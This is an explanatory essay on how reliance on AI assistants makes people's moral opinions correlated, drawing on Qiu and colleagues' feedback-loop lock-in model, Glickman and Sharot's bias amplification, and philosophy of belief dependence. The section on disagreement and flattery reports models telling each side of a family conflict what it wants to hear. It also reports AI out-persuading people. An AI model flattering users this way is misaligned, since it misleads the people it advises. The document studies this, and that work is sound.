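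*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why sources might agree more than they should: they share evidence, they talk to each other, or they have a similar background. All three can produce the same correlation, so the correlation alone does not show which is responsible. Parents might agree because they read the same AI answer about secret reading, because one parent read it and told the rest, or because years of using the same assistant have taught them to reason alike. If they only read the same answer, a survey about diaries might be unaffected, but if they have learned to reason alike, it would suffer from the same dependence even if none of them had ever asked about diaries.

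Pilditch and colleagues also report that ordinary people tend to overlook how much repetition shared evidence creates, so a developer shouldn't trust its intuition here. Formal tools also have limits, because standard causal networks contain no loops. Parents create loops when they talk to one another, and so do models when they learn from the parents they advise. Pilditch and colleagues argue that these networks cannot properly represent even a small group of people who all talk to each other, and that more computing power would not help. The diagram above therefore covers only one model and one round of advice, and omits the double counting that builds up as developers train new versions.

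### The effective number of opinions

If the developer can estimate how strongly opinions are correlated, it can express the loss as an effective number, the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information. The standard formula for n opinions with an average correlation of r between pairs is:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from comparing the precision of averages. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of v/n, where v is the variance of a single estimate. A correlation of r between estimates multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r, because errors that point the same way don't cancel. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent estimates whose average would be equally precise. At r = 0.1, 1,000 opinions are worth 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10 independent ones. A million opinions with the same correlation would also be worth about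 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

Here r must be the correlation that remains with the correct answer held fixed. Competent people agree partly because they are right, and a developer who used the raw correlation would penalise them for being right. The formula also assumes that each opinion has about the same variance and gets the same weight. It describes only how much an average would vary, so if every parent has the same constant bias, the average of their opinions will too, however large their effective number.

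The share of people who copied the AI can be used to estimate how much the AI contributed to r, the correlation between people's errors. Measuring r directly would require known correct answers to moral questions, which nobody has. Suppose a proportion s of a large group copies one AI, everyone else judges independently, and the AI is about as reliable as a person. Two people picked at random are both copiers with probability s², and their errors are then perfectly correlated, so r is about s². If a fifth of parents copy the assistant, r is 0.04 and the survey average is worth at most 1/r, or 25, independent opinions.

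That figure is the value of the plain average, but the survey can contain more information than the average uses. If 317 of 1,000 people copied the AI, r is about 0.1 and the average is worth about 10 opinions. A developer who knew which 317 copied could count the AI once and the other 683 people separately, giving 684 independent opinions. In this example, finding out who copied is worth far more than surveying another million people. Finding out depends on how the developer collects opinions.

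The effective number is also a poor guide to whether a majority is right. In a very large group where everyone, including the AI, is right 60 per cent of the time and a fifth of the people copy the AI, the effective number is 25. A majority of 25 independent people would be right about 85 per cent of the time. But when the AI is wrong, only 48 per cent of the large group are right (60 per cent of the four fifths who judge alone), so the majority is wrong too. The majority is therefore right as often as the AI, 60 per cent of the time.

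Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter gives the general condition from work by Boland and others on groups with an opinion leader. If people are right with probability p when they judge alone, majorities in very large groups become reliable only if the probability of following the leader is below 1 − 1/(2p). This limit is one sixth for p = 0.6 and four ninths for p = 0.9. It is higher for good judges because they can outvote a mistaken leader even when many of them follow it.

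Below such limits, dependence does not necessarily make a majority's opinion worthless. Jaksland (2022), in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, considered the most damaging pattern dependence could take. He found that a group still does better than its average member when the members are fairly competent and the dependence among them is moderate. He accepts that this cannot settle how much majorities of philosophers are worth, because their competence and dependence are both unknown. The same is true of parents, but the result is a reason not to dismiss every survey in which some people have used AI.

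Someone who knows what the AI said can learn more from the same survey than which answer won a majority. Suppose the AI says "yes" in the group where a fifth copy it. If "yes" is correct, about 68 per cent of people should say "yes" (the fifth who copy, plus 60 per cent of the rest). If "no" is correct, about 52 per cent should still say "yes" (the fifth who copy, plus 40 per cent of the rest). A result of 52 per cent is therefore strong evidence for "no", even though most people said "yes".

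### One hundred answers, counted in different ways

The same reasoning applies to a small survey. Suppose a developer asks 100 people a yes-or-no moral question, with no initial reason to favour either answer. Sixty of them repeat the AI's "yes". The other 40 judge alone, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and 18 say "yes" while 22 say "no". The total is 78 "yes" and 22 "no".

A person who is right 60 per cent of the time is 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, times as likely to say "yes" when it is correct as when it isn't. Each independent "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by 1.5, and each independent "no" divides them by 1.5. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, its "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33.

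| What the developer counts | Calculation | Odds on "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 people as independent | 1.5⁵⁶ | About 7 billion to 1 | Almost 1 |
| The 40 who judged alone, and the AI once | 1.5⁻⁴ × 2.33 | About 0.46 to 1 | About 0.32 |
| Only the 40 who judged alone | 1.5⁻⁴ | About 0.20 to 1 | About 0.16 |

The last row is correct if the AI only repeats opinions that the developer has already counted. For example, the developer may have trained it on the answers of three of the 18 people who judged alone and said "yes". The AI's advice then adds nothing to the 40 answers. Those three would have to be unrepresentative, since an AI that followed the majority of the 40 would have said "no". If the developer had picked them for their good judgment, that choice would be some further evidence about how much weight they deserve, but it wouldn't justify an extra vote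 for the AI.

The near certainty in the first row is an error under any reasonable assumptions. The other two figures depend more on the reliabilities assumed. If the independent people are right only 55 per cent of the time, their four-vote margin for "no" is weaker evidence, and counting the AI once gives a probability of 0.51 for "yes". If they are right 60 per cent of the time, "yes" is more likely than "no" only if the AI's reliability is above about 83.5 per cent. Since nobody knows these reliabilities for moral questions, a developer should repeat the calculation over a range of values and report whether the conclusion changes.

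Reweighting also cannot recover the views that the 60 people who gave copied answers might have reached on their own. With 100 independent judgments, the developer would have known a good deal more.

### Whether a dependent believer adds anything

The calculation gives the 60 people who repeated the AI no weight of their own. Most philosophers who write about disagreement would agree. Adam Elga calls it "completely uncontroversial" that an additional opinion should move us only to the extent that it is independent of those we have already counted. But philosophers have struggled to say exactly what kind of dependence makes an opinion worthless.

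Barnett's *Belief Dependence* proposes a test based on prediction. One person's belief depends completely on a second person's if, before learning what the first person concluded, we could be certain that she would hold the belief if the second person did. Her agreement then adds no further evidence. The main example is a logic exam in which Beth and Chad are each right five times in six. After seeing Beth's answer, an observer should be about 83 per cent confident in it. If Chad reaches the same answer independently, confidence rises to 25/26, or about 96 per cent, because the probability is 25/36 that both are right and 1/36 that both are wrong. If Chad always copies Beth, confidence stays at 83 per cent.

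Opinions can be dependent in this way even when nobody copies anyone else. Barnett imagines millions of people who determine the sex of chicks by the same method, which is right 90 per cent of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. Even if they learned it separately and never met, their unanimous verdict on one chick is worth no more than a single verdict, since anyone who knew the method could have predicted that they would agree. Similarly, a developer that has surveyed its own assistant's users gains no further evidence by surveying users of a rival's assistant if the two assistants predictably give the same answer to a question and both sets of users predictably accept it.

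Unpredictability alone doesn't make an opinion valuable either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. We can't be sure what he will say, and he is right more often than wrong, but once we know Beth's answer, we learn only about the die from his. Barnett treats this as a mixture of copying and irrelevant noise. The same applies to a user who accepts an assistant's advice except when she is in a bad mood.

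Alvin Goldman had put a similar view in terms of probabilities in 2001. Applied to the assistant, his argument starts from the AI's advice and asks how much a user's agreement should add to it. The answer is a ratio:

(probability that she accepts the advice if it is right) ÷ (probability that she accepts it if it is wrong)

We multiply the odds by this ratio. For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so her agreement changes nothing. The same is true of a user who accepts 80 per cent of good advice and 80 per cent of bad advice. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. His ratio also applies to the moody user without a special rule, so it is easier to calculate with than Barnett's test.

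Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle because he thinks the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and finds Goldman's examples unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers, but he also thinks the principle points towards a truth about information cascades, in which people who decide in turn follow earlier choices instead of using their own evidence.

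One reason to give numbers some weight is that followers usually choose whom to follow. If thousands of people trust an adviser, perhaps many of them had good reasons to. We can allow for this in Goldman's ratio if we are unsure how reliable the adviser is, since a good adviser may attract more followers than a bad one. But people choose AI assistants for many reasons besides moral judgment. An assistant may come with their phone or write good computer code, and some people may prefer one that tends to agree with them. The number of people who use an assistant is therefore weak evidence that its moral advice is sound.

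Jennifer Lackey goes further than Coady and denies that we need any principle about dependence among epistemic peers, people who have equally good evidence and reason equally well. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, that she begins by setting aside partial dependence. If two experts separately read the same new book and both accept its thesis, each has tested it against her own expertise, so their agreement plainly counts for more than one opinion. The dispute is about beliefs that rest entirely on someone else's.

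Barnett reports that Lackey distinguishes autonomous from non-autonomous dependence in those cases. A person depends on a source autonomously when she assesses its reliability, watches for reasons to doubt it and compares its claims with her other beliefs. Her agreement then adds some support. A person who merely parrots the source adds none, but Lackey says this is because parroting is irrational, so that person is not a peer.

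Barnett replies that this works only if "peers" means people who reason equally well. If it means people who are right equally often, someone who parrots a reliable source is a peer, and we still need a principle about dependence to explain why her opinion adds nothing. His chick-sexers raise a harder problem for Lackey, because they all reason well by any standard, yet the opinions of millions of them still count as one.

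### Users who check the advice first

The disagreement matters most for users who think about an assistant's answer before accepting it, such as the mother who tested the assistant's point about trust against what she knew of her daughter. Lackey would count her opinion because she used her own judgment. Barnett would ask whether we could have known beforehand that she would agree. Goldman's ratio depends on whether she would have been less likely to agree if the advice had been wrong.

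These tests often lead to the same conclusion. In one of Barnett's cases, Chad checks the answer he has copied and has a 50 per cent chance of finding and correcting any mistake. He keeps every right answer and half of the wrong ones, so Goldman's ratio is 2. If he ends up agreeing with Beth, our confidence rises from 83 to about 91 per cent, less than it would if he had worked independently.

The tests give different results for a conscientious user who always ends up agreeing. Suppose a father spends ten minutes on every answer, looks for problems and has never rejected the assistant's advice, good or bad. He seems to meet Lackey's description of autonomous dependence, yet his agreement has no weight under Barnett's test or Goldman's ratio. Lackey could reply that someone who never finds a fault isn't really watching for faults. But then checking gets its value from the chance that it will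 lead to rejection when the advice is wrong, which is what Goldman's ratio measures. The time he spends checking and his sincerity are not evidence that the advice is right.

A different kind of user checks the assistant rather than each answer. She tries it on some moral questions she has already thought through, decides that it is sensible and from then on accepts what it tells her. Barnett argues that when we already know about such an assessment, her later agreement adds no further evidence. In the 100-person example, her test might justify raising our estimate of the AI's reliability above 70 per cent, but it would not justify counting her "yes" as another vote. She has still tested the assistant only once even if she goes on to accept its advice on 50 more questions.

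A developer that labels each participant as an AI user or a non-user will miss some of these differences. Barnett stresses that dependence is a property of opinions, not people. One person may defer to the assistant when its answer sounds certain and work the problem out herself when its answer is hedged, so her agreement is worthless in the first case but valuable in the second. Agreement from a user who tends to disagree with the assistant can be worth more than agreement from an independent person. In Barnett's extreme example, Beth and Chad are each right five times in six but never make the same mistake, so whenever they agree, they must be right. A schoolteacher who knows where the assistant usually goes wrong might partly approximate this.

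Even weak checks can add up to strong evidence when many people make them. Suppose the 60 people who agreed with the AI had each checked its answer, and that each accepts right advice 95 per cent of the time and wrong advice 90 per cent of the time. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds of "yes" by only about 1.06. If the checks are independent, 60 acceptances multiply the odds by about 26, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.32 to 0.92.

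But the checks are unlikely to be independent. All 60 people read much the same argument, and if it contains a mistake that is hard for most parents to see, they will miss it together. If their checks always succeed or fail together, they count as one check, and the probability rises only to about 0.33. How far it rises above that depends almost entirely on whether different people test the advice against different things. The checks may come close to independence if each parent compares the advice with their own family's experience, but probably not if they only consider whether it sounds reasonable.

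Krügel's participants tended to agree with whichever side ChatGPT had argued, which gives some reason to doubt that people are good at telling right moral advice from wrong. Barnett suggests asking how likely someone was to be persuaded by a good argument, and how likely by a bad one. A developer could estimate this by randomly giving people opposite advice on many questions. At most one piece of advice in each pair can be right, so if people accept both equally often on every question, their acceptance is no evidence that the advice is right. The developer can learn this without knowing any of the right answers. If people accept one side more often, the experiment can't show whether they are recognising the truth or sharing a prejudice.

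People who checked the advice and rejected it must count as well. At the acceptance rates above, the probability of a rejection is 5 per cent if the advice is right and 10 per cent if it is wrong, so each rejection halves the odds that the advice is right. Suppose the checks are independent and five more people consulted the AI, rejected its "yes" and answered "no". Their rejections divide the odds by 32, which more than cancels the 60 acceptances. The probability of "yes" falls from 0.92 to about 0.27. A developer would miss these five people by asking about AI use only among those who agreed with the AI.

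## Checking whether views converge as models are retrained

The calculations so far cover one model and one round of advice. Over many rounds of retraining, dependence can build up into lock-in, where a view is so entrenched that new evidence no longer shifts it.

### How a loop could entrench a belief

Qiu and colleagues worked out the conditions for this in a mathematical model. In the model, a group of users and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown quantity, such as the share of teenagers who would stop confiding in a parent who read their messages. Each round has four steps.

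1. Observation. Each user makes a new observation of the quantity, with some random error. Her private belief is the average of all her observations so far. If σ² is the variance of a single observation's error, her private belief has a precision of t/σ² after t rounds.
2. Listening. She hears the AI's latest estimate and multiplies its stated precision by λ2, her trust in the AI. If λ2 is 1, she takes the AI's confidence at face value, and if it is 0.1, she counts it at a tenth.
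3. Combination. She averages the two estimates, weighting each by its precision. The result is her combined belief, and its precision is the sum of the two.
4. Learning. The AI hears every user's combined belief and combines them in the same way, multiplying each user's precision by λ1. This number represents how strongly the AI learns from human preferences.

The AI never hears a private belief. It hears combined beliefs, which already include what it told the users earlier, so it double counts them, and the users double count its replies for the same reason. Qiu and colleagues put all the trust levels into a trust matrix, with a row for each listener and a column for each source:

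```
            AI    user 1   user 2   ...
AI          0     λ1       λ1
user 1      λ2    0        0
user 2      λ2    0        0
...
```

The zeros between users mean that they don't talk to one another.

An opinion takes two rounds to travel from the users to the AI and back. In a group of N members including the AI, the AI adds up the precisions of the N − 1 users, each multiplied by λ1, and every user then multiplies the total by λ2. Each round trip therefore multiplies the confidence that entered it by (N − 1)λ1λ2. Over repeated trips, this confidence shrinks toward zero if the product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

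Suppose λ1 is 0.05 and there are 100 users, so N is 101. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that σ² is 1 and the AI makes no observations of its own. If λ2 is 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, and if λ2 is 0.3, the product is 1.5. The table shows how confident one user becomes in each case.

| Round | Precision that her own evidence supports | Precision that all 100 users' evidence supports | Her actual precision, λ2 = 0.1 | Her actual precision, λ2 = 0.3 |
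|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 16 | 59 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 36 | 640 |
| 30 | 30 | 3,000 | 56 | 5,183 |
| 40 | 40 | 4,000 | 76 | 39,811 |

With the lower trust, confidence grows at a steady rate, as the evidence does. After 40 rounds, the user's own observations still make up just over half the weight in her combined belief. She is much less confident than she could be, because she discounts the AI so heavily that she gets little benefit from what 99 other people have seen.

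With the higher trust, evidence still arrives at a steady rate, but each circuit multiplies the existing confidence by 1.5. From round 27 on, she is more confident than all 100 users' combined evidence would justify. By round 40, her own observations make up a thousandth of the weight, so almost nothing she notices in her own family can change her mind.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if the product is 1 or less, everyone's belief approaches the truth with probability 1. If the product is greater than 1, that probability is zero. The printed theorem mistakenly uses the symbol for private beliefs. A private belief is the average of someone's own observations, so it approaches the truth at any level of trust. The proof in the appendix uses the error of the combined beliefs, and the theorem makes sense only for those.

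In this theorem, a belief is false if it differs from the truth by any amount. In the example with the higher trust, early observations permanently keep most of the weight, and the final estimate is about as accurate as an average of ten observations from each user, or 1,000 in total. If their errors are independent, the group's error is only about 3 per cent of the typical error of a single observation, so the lock-in does little damage. The lock-in is much more dangerous if the early observations share a mistake, for example because most parents had read the same misleading article, since better evidence would arrive too late to correct it.

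It is unclear whether real systems are above the threshold. Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since with 100 users it is met if both trust levels exceed 0.1. With hundreds of millions of users, tiny amounts of trust would be enough. But they add that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large N does not guarantee lock-in. If the AI averages its users' confidence rather than adding it up, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ2, so lock-in requires users to give the AI's estimate more weight than its stated confidence calls for. The paper doesn't estimate either trust level for a real system. It also leaves open how far fact-checking, or abilities that an AI doesn't learn from people, would counteract the loop.

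### A simulated public and a year of real conversations

People usually express moral opinions in sentences rather than numbers, so Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in words. They had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play members of the public and the same model play an expert. The topics were four contested claims from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In each round, the expert read the members' opinions and stated a view based on them, and then the members revised their opinions. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

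On all four topics, the opinions gathered near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Opinions on this began in two camps that together averaged about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

The instructions may explain some of this. Qiu and colleagues told the members that the expert knew the topic well, and told them to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. This would push opinions away from the middle even without a loop. The members also ran on the same model, so they shared its tendencies. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups of identical models approved more of breaking moral norms after six rounds of discussion than the same model did alone. Human groups shift in a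 similar direction, but the paper found that the causes were mostly different, so a drift among simulated people is weak evidence about real ones. The members also never received new evidence about their topic, so the simulation shows that their opinions converged, but not that they would have resisted good reasons to change their minds.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site offering access to OpenAI's models. The researchers used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, then arranged these in a tree, with narrow clusters inside broader ones. Their main analysis used only the 2.5 per cent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

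Their measure, lineage diversity, starts by picking two concepts at random from the users' messages and finding the smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and C is the number in that cluster, the diversity is:

1 − log(average of T/C over all pairs) ÷ log T

If no two concepts share a cluster smaller than the whole tree, C equals T and the diversity is 1. If all the concepts are identical, the diversity is 0. In a tree of a million concepts, it would be 0.5 if every pair shared a cluster of 1,000.

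Over the year, value-laden concepts became less diverse in messages to GPT-4 but more diverse in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model. A general trend could have many causes, so Qiu and colleagues also used a regression kink design to test whether the trend bent sharply on the days when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sharp bend on the day of a switch makes the new version a plausible cause.

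On the main measure of diversity, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes for which there were data. Two of these results held up fairly well on other measures, but the third, for the later GPT-3.5-turbo update, did not. Only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant fall after that update, and one pointed upwards. A separate analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for differences between them. All six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

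Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because people discover more uses for the models. The analysis is also limited as evidence about moral opinion, because it counts the concepts people mention and ignores what they think about them. Two parents who write about privacy and teenagers look alike in these data even if one defends secret reading and the other condemns it. Nor can the version changes confirm the whole loop, because a new version could alter what people write about by answering differently, even if it had learned nothing from the people its predecessor advised.

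### One turn of the loop in the laboratory

Other experiments have followed a bias from people to an AI and back to people. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported the best known of these in 2024, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw each array of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65 per cent of new arrays.

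A new group of people then worked with this system. Before they saw any of its answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While working with it, they did so 56 per cent of the time on average and 61 per cent in the last block. They gave each of these answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same array, so they had picked up its general tendency instead of copying particular answers. When Glickman and Sharot replaced the AI with people who had learned from the first group's answers, the bias didn't grow.

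The AI exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot gave it accurate labels and switched 3 per cent of them towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3 per cent bias without exaggerating it. When they gave it random labels, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", it chose "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help predict the label, the best guess is always the more common one. The same could happen with moral ratings, where people often disagree. Suppose 53 per cent of raters prefer an answer that condemns secret reading, and nothing in a question reveals which raters will judge the answer. A model that always gives the answer most likely to please will condemn secret reading every time.

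The label on the advice also mattered. People switched their answer in 11 per cent of disagreements with another person, but in 32 per cent when Glickman and Sharot labelled the same kind of human answers as an AI's. Most studies of moral advice found that such labels made little difference, so this effect may depend on people expecting machines to be good at the task.

The bias went through the loop only once, because nobody trained a second AI on the second group's answers. The tasks also had correct answers, so the researchers could show that the loop does not always do harm. In another task, estimating how many dots were moving to the right, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

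Later work supports parts of this result without repeating the same experiment. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, measured people's stereotypes about images of White men and women, then exposed them to a simulated AI with similar biases. People's biases grew, and this was repeated in several samples of English-speaking adults. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, in which people kept repeating a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped working with it, although they could do the diagnosis task well without help. The paper reports that warnings reduced this effect, whereas warnings did not protect users of biased autocomplete. That may be because mistakes in the diagnosis task were easy to see once people looked for them, while a slanted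 argument is harder to recognise.

### The range of reasons in model answers

If training on divided opinion exaggerates the majority, models' judgments on difficult moral questions should be more uniform than people's. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, using 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, the researchers asked language models for as many judgments as forum members had given, then compared how often models and people found the behaviour acceptable.

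The models gave proportions similar to the human ones when people nearly all agreed. When people were evenly divided, the GPT models' proportions differed from the human ones by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time. Pooling several models' answers only reduced the gap to about 30 points.

Russo and colleagues also sorted the reasons behind the judgments into 60 values, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of the values in the models' reasons, but only 35.2 per cent of those in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent in the models' reasons and 5.5 per cent in people's. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the models' reasons were more concentrated on them and tended to leave out the rest. Protection and child welfare, for example, appeared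 relatively less often than in people's reasons. A father who asks a model about his daughter's messages might therefore get an answer with a good deal about her autonomy and too little about keeping her safe.

One model mentions fewer values than a crowd does, which is unsurprising because a single person probably would too. But when thousands of parents consult the same assistant instead of their friends and relatives, they all hear reasons drawn from one range rather than many.

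The narrowness is at least partly a default that developers could change. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with values that people tend to raise on the topic, the models' answers became more varied and closer to human ones. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) similarly reports that even some smaller models weigh moral considerations well when researchers prompt them better.

None of this establishes that people's own reasons have narrowed. Russo and colleagues studied what models write, and a parent may add reasons that the assistant left out. The experiments on chatbot influence make it plausible that some users adopt the assistant's reasons along with its verdict. But Lyu and colleagues, for instance, measured how far people's moral inclinations moved, not how many different reasons they gave afterwards.

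### Disagreement between models, and flattery

A shared adviser produces consensus only if it gives everyone much the same advice. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), four models from different companies judged 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole by choosing among five verdicts about who was at fault. Any two models agreed on 63 to 77 per cent of the dilemmas. If people keep using one company's assistant, their views could grow more like those of its other users but still differ from those of people who use rival assistants. The country as a whole would then look as divided as before, even though views within each group varied less.

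The same model also changed its verdict when the question changed form. Trivial edits to the story changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, no more than asking the same question again did. Retelling the story from another point of view, without altering the conflict, changed 24 per cent. Asking models to give an explanation before their verdict changed 23 per cent. When the researchers gave no instructions and let the models reply freely, as they would to an ordinary user, over half of the verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38 to 9 per cent. Models that write out their reasoning at length before answering were also unstable. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

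Across the different ways of asking, these changes cleared the narrator more than four times as often as they blamed the narrator. If the changes had been random, they would have added noise to the advice but left its average tendency alone, and thousands of parents would still have been pushed in one direction. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also cite work by Cheng and others, in which models took both sides of nearly half the conflicts when each side told its own version. A father who describes his worries might hear that checking the messages was understandable, and his daughter might hear from the same assistant that he betrayed her trust.

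Flattery of this kind can entrench opinions without producing a consensus, because each user may mistake the AI's repetition of her own view for a second opinion. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising an AI merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, however, opinions lock in less easily in a small chamber. With one user and one AI, N − 1 is 1, so λ1λ2 must exceed 1, which means at least one of them must trust the other's stated confidence at more than face value. The parent and assistant in the first example of double counting, who trusted each other fully, were exactly at this threshold.

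Models can also disagree about verdicts but give advice in a similar way. In *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026), four small, inexpensive models answered 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, another Reddit forum. The models differed a good deal, and one leaned towards recommending a break-up almost twice as strongly as another. But all four hedged and reassured far more than the forum's top-voted replies did. In those replies, language that told people what to do or gave them permission to do it was about five times as common as language that merely validated their feelings, whereas in the models' advice validation was about four times as common as direction.

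The contrast was largest where commenters agreed most. On 153 posts where at least 70 per cent of commenters favoured leaving, the top replies scored 0.87 on an index of how far advice leaned towards leaving rather than staying, while the models scored between 0.34 and 0.57. Reddit voters reward blunt advice, and van Nuenen doesn't treat the forum as a standard of good judgment. His method also counts words and phrases, so it captures tone better than the quality of advice. But his results do suggest that a count of verdicts could miss some kinds of convergence. The users of four assistants might still disagree about secret reading but all come to think that the right response to any family conflict is to talk it through.

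The evidence therefore doesn't support predicting a single moral consensus. Models give a narrower range of reasons than people do, and their advice has a common style, both of which could make opinions more alike. But differences between companies could divide people into clusters, and flattery could entrench the views people already hold. A developer needs measures that distinguish these outcomes.

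### Signs to monitor

A developer can track how much people's verdicts vary by putting the same moral questions to comparable samples of people every year. If a share p of them answers "yes", the chance that two people picked at random disagree is about 2p(1 − p). The developer should calculate this within each assistant's users as well as for everyone together, because convergence within each group may not change the overall figure. Suppose 60 per cent of parents condemn secret reading, and the share is at first the same among users of two equally popular assistants. The chance of disagreement is 48 per cent, both overall and within each group. Later, 90 per cent of one assistant's users condemn it and 30 per cent of the other's do. The overall figures are still 60 and 48 per cent, but the chance of disagreement within the two groups has fallen to 18 and 42 per cent, or 30 per cent on average.

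Verdicts can also stay the same while the reasons for them narrow. Russo and colleagues measured the variety of reasons with normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same reason and 1 if all the reasons are equally common:

−(sum of p × log p over all reasons) ÷ log K

Here p is the share of people who give a particular reason, and K is the number of different reasons. Suppose every parent in a survey condemns secret reading, and their main reasons fall into four kinds with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The entropy is 0.92. If the shares later become 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent, it drops to 0.42. Every parent still condemns secret reading, but one good objection to the most common reason could now undermine most of the support for that verdict. The people or software sorting the reasons should use the same categories each year. Van Nuenen avoided having language models rate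 advice because this would have made his measurements circular. The same risk arises when a developer uses its assistant to sort reasons that people may have learned from that assistant.

A fall in either kind of variety calls for further checks but doesn't prove a fault, since people can also converge because they have heard a good argument. In lock-in, by contrast, people stop responding to evidence. The developer can test for this by giving a random half of its participants a relevant new fact or argument, then comparing their opinions with the other half's. If the question is whether parents should secretly read their teenagers' messages, the new fact might be a finding about whether teenagers whose parents do this are any safer. The test should include arguments on both sides, because people who already lean one way may accept anything that supports their view.

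Some resistance to new arguments is reasonable, since a mother with a lot of experience should change her mind less than someone who has never thought about the question. In the model, the sign of lock-in is confidence that grows faster than the evidence for it, so participants should also say how sure they are and what they base their view on. If users of an assistant become surer every year, have no more evidence of their own and respond less to new arguments than equally experienced people who don't use it, lock-in becomes a serious possibility. This check also works when an assistant flatters its users, which might not make their verdicts any less varied.

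New model releases can help show what caused a change in users' opinions. A developer can ask the old and new versions identically worded questions, each in several framings, and see which answers have changed. Since news and holidays can coincide with a release, it is safer to give the new version to a random half of users first and compare their later opinions with those of the other half. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to run such experiments. They suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some of the people who install it.

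A staggered release shows whether the model changes people's opinions, but not whether those opinions then change the next model. To test that, the developer could train two copies of the next model, one with the opinions it collected after the last release and one without them. If the copy with the newer opinions moves further towards what the last model was telling people, the last model's advice may be influencing the new one through those opinions. To check, the developer could train a third copy on newer opinions from people who had been randomly assigned to keep the version before the last model. If that copy moves less, the last model's advice likely explains the difference.

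## Deciding which AI influence discredits an opinion

Suppose a staggered release shows that the assistant has made parents more likely to condemn secret reading. The developer must still decide whether to give their opinions less weight for that reason. People get most of their moral views from other people, and nobody dismisses a woman's belief that stealing is wrong because she learned it from her mother.

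### The objection that all moral opinion is taught

Parents, schools, religions and newspapers shaped moral opinion long before AI existed. If outside influence disqualified an opinion, no opinions would be left to count. Baum accepts this. He points out that people refine their moral views through open debate rather than starting with fixed ones, and he calls the resulting changes "a feature, not a bug". So a developer can't discard an opinion just because an AI influenced it. Anyone who wants to treat an assistant's influence differently from a school's has to identify a relevant difference between them.

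An assistant advises far more people than any teacher does. That scale makes their opinions less independent, but it doesn't show that the view they share is mistaken. A national church can also teach millions of people the same lesson, so a developer that discounts agreement among its assistant's users should discount agreement among the church's members too.

A stronger reply is that the developer influences the opinions and then counts them. A mother who teaches her son that stealing is wrong doesn't later use his opinion as evidence that it is. Governments have written school curricula and then cited public support for whatever the curricula praised, but that was a bad argument too. The reply is sound, but it is an objection to the developer's use of the opinions rather than to the opinions themselves. A children's charity that surveyed the same parents might learn something from the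 view they had copied from the assistant, whereas the developer already knew what its assistant would say. A party that both influences and counts opinions also gains from influencing them, so outsiders have more reason to check what it did.

A third reply is that AI is more persuasive than people are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. The AI moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had spent about eight hours researching the topics.

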